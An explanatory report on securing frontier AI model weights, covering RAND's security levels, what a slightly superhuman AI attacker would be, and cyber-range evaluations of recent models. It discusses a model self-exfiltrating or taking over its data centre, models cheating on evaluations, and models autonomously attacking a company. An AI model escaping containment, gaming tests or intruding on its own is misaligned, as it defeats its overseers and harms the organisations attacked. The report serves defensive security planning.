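# What security against slightly superhuman AI would require, and how it differs from present needs

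## What is protected and how security levels are measured

Frontier AI security is the part of computer security that aims to keep the most capable AI models, and the know-how behind them, in the hands of the organisations that built them. Its usual opponents are criminals, foreign intelligence services and disloyal employees. Developers may also have to defend against a slightly superhuman attacker, meaning an AI system that is modestly better than the best human teams at most of the work of breaking into computers, but is still bound by physics, sound mathematics and the limits of its access. Outsiders could use such a system against a developer, or the attacker could be the model the developer is trying to guard.

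A developer mainly guards the file containing the model's weights, the vast set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights hold most of the value of training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost. He still needs computing power to run the model, and he needs its architecture (the layout of the model before training begins), which he may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

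Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. The thief can duplicate it any number of times, and the monitoring and usage limits on the developer's own servers don't apply to a model running elsewhere, so nearly all the protection has to come before the theft. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

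The size of model weights helps the defender. A frontier model fills terabytes, so a thief has to move a great deal of data past any monitoring, and most legitimate uses of a model don't require anyone to read the whole file. The architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorise. However, paying customers expect to reach a commercial model online at any hour, which rules out the simplest defence of keeping the weights in a locked room with no network connection.

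Theft is also only one way to lose control of a model. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means nobody copies the model without permission, from integrity, which means nobody alters it without permission. Someone who slips poisoned examples into the training data violates integrity without copying the model. RAND's 2024 work covers theft, copying and mimicry, but not integrity, including training-data poisoning. A developer could therefore reach the top of RAND's scale and still not know whether someone had tampered with its model.

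Exfiltration is the movement of protected data, such as weights, out of the systems meant to hold it. Self-exfiltration is exfiltration caused by the model itself. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers know of before the maker has fixed it. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, whether from a grudge, for money or under pressure. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Designers try to keep it small because a failure in any part of it can compromise security.

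### The RAND scale

The scale for measuring weight protection comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is also the source of the figures above. RAND interviewed 32 experts: six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. It combined their views with academic, commercial and official literature.

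RAND first listed 38 attack vectors, which are single routes by which an attacker can get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into data or networks (such as tapped lines or signals that leak from equipment), physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, including bribery and extortion. RAND included most vectors because there was evidence that somebody had used them. It included a few based on expert testimony about operations that never became public, or on a majority judgement that the technique was new but likely.

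Much of the list is mundane. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. The list's variety matters more than its exotic entries because strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent software security can still lose its weights if an engineer takes a bribe or someone leaves a spare copy on a poorly protected server.

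RAND then defined five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities, and matched a security level to each.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur or untargeted attack | 1, with some expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attack by a professional | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
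| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | About 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operation of a leading state agency | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation of the most capable states | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations. The top cyber powers, for example, can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Money is a poor guide to the difference between a syndicate and a state, because an OC4 team also has legal cover and can intercept communications at the level of national infrastructure. An OC5 team adds expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND put insiders in OC3, even though a disgruntled researcher doesn't have ten colleagues or a million dollars, because a robust defence against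 insiders costs about as much as one against a syndicate.

The experts rated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each vector, on a scale from 1 (up to a 20% chance) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. For direct access to zero-days at scale, meaning a ready supply of unknown flaws, OC1 and OC2 score 1, OC3 scores 2, OC4 scores 4 and OC5 scores 5. The largest increase is from OC3 to OC4, the first class with state attackers. For finding and exploiting an individual zero-day, the scores are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, so in the experts' judgement a good criminal group (OC3) can usually manage one but will struggle to keep a stock of them.

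These numbers have several limits. They apply to a victim with no more than SL1 protection, the ordinary defences of an average technology company. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when the theft still needs several further steps. The numbers also summarise opinions that differed widely, especially on the supply of zero-days. RAND warned that they may understate the threat, since many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

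The scores describe 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very quickly: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), password cracking, and all five attacks specific to AI. It did not mark the search for zero-days, although a slightly superhuman attacker would excel at that kind of work.

RAND first assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level whose attacker class scores above 1 on the vector that the measure addresses, then adjusted the assignments over several rounds with its experts. Nine vectors in the table (eight according to RAND's text), including armed break-ins and spies who apply for jobs, score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher only for states. A developer needs to defend against these vectors only if it plans for attacks by states.

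Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 consist of good industry practice, applied thinly at SL1 and thoroughly at SL2. At SL3 the developer reduces the number of people and programs that can touch the weights and builds two independent layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four such layers and SL5 requires eight. From SL4 upward, RAND does not trust assurances about software at the critical points and wants the protection in hardware. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve customers, and RAND acknowledged that serving customers at this level would take more research. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

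The interviewees largely agreed about the bottom of the scale but disagreed about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, no list of measures can achieve SL5. RAND offered its lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a standard. A later project, the SL5 Standard, takes up the task of writing one for the top level.

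The scale has nonetheless remained in use. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, bases its own levels on it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme from weights to research know-how and reprints the five attacker classes unchanged. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays that report, notes that Reuters could not verify it, and describes the RAND levels as widely accepted.

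### How surely, and for how long

Security levels are widely accepted, but what it means for a developer to be secure at a given level is not settled. No defence is certain to hold, and one that stops most attacks will still fail eventually if attackers keep trying. A level therefore also needs to specify the probability that the defence holds and the period over which it has to hold.

RAND gives neither. It describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". "Most" could mean 51% or 99%. At 51%, a developer facing two independent top-priority operations would have only about a one in four chance of keeping its weights from being stolen (0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26).

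Dean fills both gaps. On his definition a developer has reached a level when it has a 95% chance of withstanding an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal the weights in under two months. That sounds demanding until one runs it forward. Two years contain twelve periods of two months, and if the risk is the same in each, and independent from one to the next, the chance of coming through all of them is

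0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

So a developer that continuously met Dean's version of SL5, while under constant attack at OC5 strength, would have a 46% chance of having its weights stolen within two years.

Assuming constant risk could make the two-year figure of 54% too high or too low. Intruders who have had a year to map the network and recruit staff are more dangerous than they were in their first week, which would lower the figure. But part of Dean's 5% may reflect doubt about whether the defences contain a fatal flaw at all. A system that has survived its first few months under attack probably has no such flaw, so its later risk is lower. In the extreme case, where the only risk is a flaw that would be exposed at once, the two-year figure stays at 95%. How risk changes over time depends on the attacker and the system, and is not part of the definition.

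Dean's two-month limit also determines how fast the data has to leave, and therefore how tightly the defender must restrict outgoing traffic for a model of a given size. The definition excludes a theft that takes six months, though the owner would be no better off than after a faster one.

A third reading, from late 2024, equates state-proof security, roughly SL5, with an 80 to 90% chance that a Chinese operation ranking among that state's three most important cyberattacks of the year fails to get the weights within two years. On the same assumption of constant risk, this is about 98.2 to 99.1% for each two-month period, which is stricter than Dean's 95% and allows between a sixth and a third of the risk. The RAND interviewees who thought OC5 operations more or less unstoppable would presumably doubt that any developer could reach these figures.

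Two people who both call for SL5 may therefore mean different things by it. One may accept a defence with about a 50% chance of holding for two years, while the other wants at least an 80% chance.

### Present practice, present need and the later requirement

The attackers used to define security levels also change over time, so this report uses three terms. Present practice is the protection developers have in place now. Present need is the protection needed against today's attackers, who are people and states aided by today's AI models. The later requirement is the protection developers will need once a slightly superhuman attacker exists.

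Shortfalls at these points are easy to confuse. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security. She judges that they fall well short of what defending against a state like China requires. Her claim compares present practice with present need, and it would hold even if AI models never improved again. A developer could meet that need completely, reach SL5 on the strictest of the three readings, and still not know how it would fare against a slightly superhuman attacker, because the highest attacker class on RAND's scale is a thousand people with a billion dollars. None of the five classes covers an AI system that is better than those people at breaking into computers but cannot itself act physically and has no state backing.

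## What a slightly superhuman attacker is

RAND grades attackers by people, money and time. For human attackers these tend to rise together, since a state that can pay a thousand specialists for years can also hire the best ones. AI systems don't follow this pattern. A model may find software flaws faster than any human team but still fail to avoid detection, and its operator may run one copy today and thirty thousand tomorrow. A definition of an AI attacker therefore has to rate it on several measures separately.

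A slightly superhuman attacker can be defined as an AI system modestly better than the best human teams at breaking into computers. Because the comparison is with teams, "system" has to cover the model, its tools and all the copies working on the same job. The work includes surveying the target, finding a flaw, building a working attack on it, moving between machines, staying unnoticed and getting the data out. A workable reading of "modestly", the vaguest word in the definition, is that the best human team could have done the same thing with several times the staff or time, and that specialists who study the attack afterwards can understand it.

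### Six axes

| Axis | Good professional | Slightly superhuman | Far beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at single tasks | Solves what a competent specialist solves | Beats the best specialists at most tasks | Uses whole classes of attack that nobody has conceived |
| Length of operation | Days to weeks | Months or more, like a state team | As long as it likes |
| Speed | Human pace | Several times faster | Finished before people can react |
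| Number of copies | One or a few | Thousands, pooling their results | Billions |
| Cost | A professional's wage | Well below that wage | Negligible |
| Physical access | That of one person | None, unless people lend it theirs | Machines of its own |

The entries are rough, and nobody has agreed on numbers for them. They are separate because each axis puts pressure on a different part of a defence. Skill determines how many unknown flaws in its software a developer should assume an attacker can find. The length of operation determines whether the attacker can stay hidden in a network for months before taking anything, as state teams do. Speed reduces the time available for repairs and human response. An attacker with enough copies can try every target, so no organisation can count on being too unimportant to attack. Cost determines who can mount the attack, and physical access determines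 how much locks, guards and staff vetting contribute.

The axes also move at different times. AI has so far changed the speed, scale and cost of real attacks, but not the skill behind them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups' work and doubts that it will change their goals, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The attacks it has seen so far fit that forecast. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports the agency's finding that AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September 2026. These attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the attackers exploited known weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that ordinary attackers lacked.

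### Lower and upper limits

A model that only matches a good professional does not meet the definition. Companies already defend against good professionals, whom RAND puts in OC2. Such a model makes familiar attacks more common, which increases the security needed now, but a defence that stops the person will mostly stop the model too. One test is whether an attacker could have got the same result by hiring somebody, in which case the model has saved the attacker money but provided no new ability.

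The upper limit is harder to place. Lisa Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, that no system specification can contain a superintelligence indefinitely. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of SL5 protection within a few years. She thinks strong containment is still worth building because it can stop a model from immediately copying itself out or taking control of the data centre, which leaves time to find better solutions.

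Thiergart did not argue for this judgement at length, but one can reconstruct a reason. A specification sets out what each part of a system may do, based on assumptions about how the hardware, software and staff behave. Its designers can only guard the attack routes they can think of. RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, for instance, rests on past operations and expert guesses about new ones. An attacker modestly ahead of humans will mostly find new openings along known routes and only occasionally discover a new route. Independent layers of protection can withstand some of these surprises. An attacker far ahead might know a way through every layer, and nobody could then calculate how much protection another layer would add.

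No defence holds "indefinitely" even against humans, including one that meets Dean's version of SL5. It is therefore more useful to set the upper limit at the point where a defender can no longer credibly estimate how long containment will last. Below that point, an estimate such as "95% over two months" is still meaningful, even if the figure is worse for an AI attacker than for a human one.

Some forecasts concern systems well above that limit. Christiano and Wiblin describe the prospect of billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks such systems could arrive soon. Defences designed for a slightly superhuman attacker would at most delay them.

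### Three hard cases

A model that is superhuman at finding flaws but poor at staying hidden does not meet the definition, because a long intrusion depends heavily on concealment and a watchful security team would catch it. But this weakness only helps a developer that has such a team, and only if the team acts before the data leaves, since detecting the theft of model weights afterward does not undo it. The model could also give the flaws it finds to human operators who know how to hide, and together they might meet the definition even if neither does alone. For decisions about software, a developer should therefore treat this model as if it met the definition.

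A model of expert skill running in 30,000 copies is harder to classify. No single copy does anything that a human expert could not do, but the comparison is between the whole system and the best human teams, so the copies count. If they can divide the work and pool what they find, the system will beat any team at searching through millions of lines of code, but it will probably lose at tasks that depend on one long chain of reasoning being correct. It qualifies as slightly superhuman if tasks that divide well make up most of an intrusion. That depends on the target and on how much of an expert's hourly work an agent can do in an hour.

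The last case is a model that excels only at cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes and ciphers. It isn't a slightly superhuman attacker, because it would be no better than anyone else at the rest of an intrusion. It couldn't break encryption that is mathematically sound and correctly built, but it could do great damage if a widely used cipher turned out to be unsound, because many other protections rely on encryption. The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026 make this case somewhat relevant in practice. To defend against such a model, a developer would have to change its encryption but could leave its guards, staff rules and network design as they were.

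### Finding unknown flaws

The public case for superhuman skill is stronger for finding unknown flaws than for any other stage of an intrusion. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of flaws, including zero-days. Most of the evidence came from the company itself, with little public detail. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, Anthropic described the model as exceptionally good at finding flaws that others had overlooked. The company also said that engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

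Public records offer an independent check. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, the research organisation METR counted the flaws that several large software projects disclosed, including cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

| Project | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, up to | Of the 2026 flaws, credited to AI |
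|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 26 |

The OpenSSL figures are the most striking, because specialists had been examining that code for many years. The rise at Firefox and Microsoft is harder to attribute, because AI is credited with finding few of the additional flaws and people may have spent more money looking. Many of the flaws found are also minor. At cURL, 22 of the 36 flaws disclosed in 2026 had the lowest severity rating.

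Attackers have not kept pace with the discoveries so far. The same analysis quotes the security company VulnCheck, which found that the number of flaws known to have been used in attacks grew by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while published flaws grew by 45%. The gap may shrink, since attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure. It may also persist, because defenders found and reported most published flaws. These records provide little information about flaws that attackers found and kept to themselves.

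### Attacks on simulated networks

Finding a flaw is only the start of an intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well they carry out the later stages on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from the first survey to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

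Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step range. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had failed to do.

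Ten attempts are few. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with anything from 26% to 88%, so the apparent doubling could be partly luck. It would not take a large gain in skill to produce it either. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a success rate of 30% would correspond to getting 96.3% of the steps right, and 60% to getting 98.4% right:

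0.963³² ≈ 0.30 and 0.984³² ≈ 0.60.

Long operations are demanding because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. At a 98.4% success rate per step, a model would complete a 320-step operation less than 1% of the time unless it noticed and repaired its mistakes. This calculation is simplified, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can go back and try again.

These ranges lacked the active defenders and defensive tools that make real networks harder to attack, and the tests did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI said it could not tell from the results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI still used ranges without active defenders when it compared open and closed models in July.

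*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper behind these ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power a model could use during the attack, so each doubling of the computing budget added a similar amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A test with a fixed budget therefore underestimates what a model could do for a well-funded attacker.

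AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of short, self-contained tasks. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, using measured times for over a third of the tasks and expert estimates for the rest. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models, down from the 8 months it had estimated the previous November. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

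That measure now has too few long tasks to find the limits of recent models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, although AISI limited both models to a small budget. Both models beat the earlier trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not say whether they had started a faster trend.

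### A harder network

In December 2026 AISI published results from a range that addresses some of the objections to earlier ranges. "Zero Energy" represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no attack route planted by AISI, so a model had to find its own way to gain administrator control of the research zone.

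AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy cyber range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with one further run cut short by an unrelated fault. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

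How the models worked matters as much as the count. AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), describes the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. This behaviour had not appeared in any of AISI's earlier ranges. It is closer to what the best human teams do than to routinely applying known methods.

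The result is not proof of a superhuman attacker. The most important reason is that the range had automated protection but no security team, and no human or AI responded to intrusions. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and disabled one of the network's security features because it didn't work well in the simulation. A set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login credentials. Finally, twelve successes against one network show that a model is reliable against that network, but not what share of other networks it could defeat.

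Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, reached a similar conclusion in remarks quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

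Other evidence comes from systems that people use. AISI spent two weeks using a range of models to look for weaknesses in a test version of its own research platform. It found several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's engineers directed the work, however, so it is better evidence of how models perform as assistants than as independent attackers. Cheating is also a reason for caution about test scores in general. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that passes by cheating has not shown the skill the test was meant to measure.

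### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI rates a model as Critical, the highest cyber level in its safety framework, if the model can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. GPT-6 Astra became its first Critical model in September 2026.

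A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level without being slightly superhuman, because the conditions for that level describe what a model can do by itself and don't compare it with people. The best human teams already meet the first condition, or something near it. RAND's experts gave state attackers a better than 80% chance of finding and exploiting an individual zero-day against a weakly protected company. A Critical model could therefore be slower than a state team, more expensive and much easier to catch. Human labour would no longer be necessary, which is a serious change. But the Critical level is near the lower edge of the definition of slightly superhuman on skill, and it doesn't cover most of the other axes.

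The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges drawn from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38%), up from 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Without human results on the same challenges, we can't tell whether Astra is better or worse at them than the best human teams.

### The hacking horizon

Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* compares AIs with people by their "hacking horizon", which is measured in the time a hacking task would take a top professional team of five people. An AI with a hacking horizon of five hours can solve half of the tasks that would take such a team five hours, at no greater cost.

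Dean estimated the horizon of the leading American company's best internal model at 10 minutes for December 2024. He forecast 50 minutes for December 2025, 5 hours for December 2026, 400 hours for August 2027 and 200,000 hours for December 2027. The early values come from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions. Competition problems are easier than real work, so Dean divided by five. An AI that can solve problems that took the fastest human team 25 hours therefore gets a horizon of 5 hours. Cybench has no harder problems, and the forecast beyond 5 hours follows an assumed acceleration of AI research.

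Progress seems to be matching or exceeding the early part of this forecast. In May 2026 Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, which takes a human about 20 hours, in more than half of its attempts. Five people would need at least four hours, which is close to the horizon Dean had forecast for the end of the year. But The Last Ones is a single undefended simulation with a planted route, so it isn't representative of hacking tasks, and the true horizon in May may have been shorter.

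Dean also converts the horizon into a number of "top-hacker-equivalents", the size of the expert team that an AI could replace on tasks of a given length. The forecast for August 2027 is 250 people for tasks that take a working day, or 10 people for tasks that take a month. Both numbers come from dividing 2,000 person-hours (five people working 400 hours each) by the length of the task, which is 8 hours for a day and 200 hours for a month.

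The horizon requires success on half of the tasks, while the definition of top-hacker-equivalents requires 95%, and the division does not adjust for the difference. It also treats person-hours as interchangeable, as though 250 people could do in a day whatever 10 people can do in a month. Dean acknowledges this second problem and assumes that the advantages of larger teams and of longer work roughly cancel out.

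### What 30,000 agents amount to

The same problem affects any attempt to count AI labour. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task with software tools and chooses its own next step. In September 2026 Anthropic reported 30,000 of them on its main internal platform. If that many agents worked around the clock for a year, they would supply

30,000 × 8,760 ≈ 263 million hours,

or about 131,000 work-years of 2,000 hours each. That is some 131 times the hours of an OC5 operation with its 1,000 or so people. The two totals would be equal even if an hour of an agent's work were worth only 27 seconds of an expert's.

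However, the number of agent-hours needed to match an expert-hour varies by task, and for some tasks no number is enough. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, and if it lacked some necessary skill, a thousand more attempts would have failed too. Repetition helps when each attempt has a small, independent chance of success. If that chance is one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Copies of the same model share the same knowledge and blind spots, so their attempts are not independent in this way. By contrast, a state team of a thousand people includes specialists who know different things and disagree with one another.

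Much of an intrusion also has to happen in order. An attacker can't explore the second machine before getting into the first, and may have to wait days for an employee to open a file. If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, no number of agents can finish the whole job more than ten times faster than one agent could. Thousands of simultaneous attempts against a live target are also much easier to notice than one patient intruder. A person or another agent then has to discard the duplicates and false reports that 30,000 searchers produce.

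All of this applies only weakly to searching for flaws in software the attacker already has. The agents can divide up the code and search it without alerting anyone, and a test can often confirm whether a suspected flaw is real. Even if each agent got much less done in an hour than a human expert, 30,000 competent agents would be far ahead of any human organisation. An agent may even get more done than an expert, since it can read code much faster.

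However, the attacker would need computing power to run the agents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $11 an hour. At that rate, 263 million hours would cost about $2.9 billion, nearly three times the $1 billion that RAND gives as the maximum budget for an entire OC5 operation. The full $1 billion would still buy about 46,000 work-years. An attacker who ran the agents on stolen computing power would avoid most of the cost.

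### Whether the systems of 2026 qualify

The best systems of 2026 are at or near the level of the best human teams at the single tasks of finding flaws and building attacks on them, and probably ahead in volume. They can act on real networks as well as simulated ones. In July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that all of it happened autonomously. There is no evidence yet that they can stay hidden from a competent security team over a long intrusion. Current systems therefore look much like the first of the hard cases.

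Length of operation is the models' weakest axis on the public evidence. The ranges with known human times take a person at most about 20 hours, and the longer of the two median runs on Zero Energy lasted less than two days. State operations run for a year or more. Nobody has published a test that long, so it is unknown whether models would fail at that length, but errors accumulate over many steps, and success on a 20-hour task does not guarantee success on a 2,000-hour one.

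The models' speed has been only partly measured. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy network, but there is no human time to compare it with. The NCSC's account of recent attacks suggests that AI already helps human attackers exploit known weaknesses faster. The models probably work at superhuman speed on a computer, but are no faster than anyone else when they have to wait for people.

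Cost and the number of copies have already reached the slightly superhuman range. A $168 run is well within the $1,000 that RAND allows an OC1 (amateur) attacker, though the price excludes the work of gaining a first foothold and bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic's 30,000 agents show that at least one developer can run enough copies, but it is much less certain that so many could cooperate well on a single intrusion.

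No system in these tests had physical access, and the definition does not require it. An AI attacker depends on a person to open doors or plug in devices.

The public evidence does not show that any 2026 system meets the full definition. GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest, and AISI believes it can probably do more than the test showed. The model's concealment and endurance remain uncertain, and a developer would be unwise to treat a lack of testing on either as a sign of weakness. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of the next version of Zero Energy and to start some runs from outside the network. Developers would learn more from a test against a staffed security team over several weeks.

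## Outside attackers who use such a model

Suppose a group outside the developer has a slightly superhuman model and wants to steal the weights. A simple argument says that RAND's top security level would still be enough to stop it:

1. SL5 stops the best operations that states can mount.
2. A slightly superhuman model adds only modestly to what those states can do.
3. So SL5 also stops outsiders who have such a model.

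The argument has some merit. On the definition used here, the best human team could match the model's work with several times the staff or time, and a defence with eight independent layers should have some margin for an opponent slightly better than expected. A criminal group with the model would still lack a state's spies, legal cover and tapped cables. However, nobody has tested whether SL5 stops the best state operations, and attackers who are "only modestly" more skilled may still be much more numerous.

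### No developer has built SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March and labelled it a preliminary draft. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware, and leaves many other controls to later versions. The draft keeps RAND's cautious wording that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations. Its stated goal is for developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is still building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

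Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on model weights, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the top operations of the most capable states.

No SL5 system exists, so nobody can use past attacks to estimate how often one would fail. Some of the design is also unsettled. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether encrypted long-distance links between a developer's sites can withstand attacks by a state, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data.

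One critic argued in late 2024 that state-proof security does not exist. On this view, no measures, including RAND's, would give a developer an 80% chance of protecting a file in constant use for two years against a top-priority state operation. The critic added that companies would refuse the isolation and supplier rules anyway, and would install something weaker and call it equivalent. This judgement was based on experience in the security field, not data, but nobody has data that would refute it. If it is right, the argument for SL5 fails regardless of what AI can do, because a determined state could already take the weights.

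### When attackers improve, the same measures give a lower level

"SL5" can refer either to the attacker a system can stop or to the security measures it has in place. RAND defines each level by the attacker it stops, and separately lists the measures it estimates are the minimum for stopping that attacker. It warned that these lists "will likely require corrections" over time. While attackers stay the same, the same systems meet both definitions. Once attackers improve, a developer can have every measure on the list and no longer stop the attacker the list was written for.

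RAND assigns defences against an attack to the security level of the weakest attackers with more than a 20% chance of carrying it out. In 2024, crime syndicates were the weakest attackers above that threshold for getting a ready supply of zero-days, so defences against such a supply start at SL3. If a model gave a lone professional a 30% chance, those defences would move down to SL2, and a developer that had completed the old SL2 list would fall short of the new one. Some other defences, such as those against armed attack, would stay where they are because the model doesn't improve a lone professional's chances in an armed break-in.

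The argument for SL5 relies on both meanings. Suppose a developer has installed everything on the SL5 list, and hostile states then obtain a slightly superhuman model. The developer still has SL5 in the sense of the list, but nobody has shown that the list stops states with such a model. The developer therefore can't be sure that it still has SL5 in the other sense, which by definition stops the best state operations. The argument holds only if the list has enough margin to withstand the states' improved attacks, and the size of that margin is unknown.

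Developers' published commitments contain the same ambiguity. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a footnote from Google DeepMind's framework, which ties the framework's security levels to RAND's goals and principles rather than to its concrete measures. Read literally, that commitment becomes more demanding whenever attackers improve. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met a goal. The paper also calls the framework's phrase "generally aligned with" RAND's levels a vague qualifier. A list of controls, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, is easier to audit but goes out of date.

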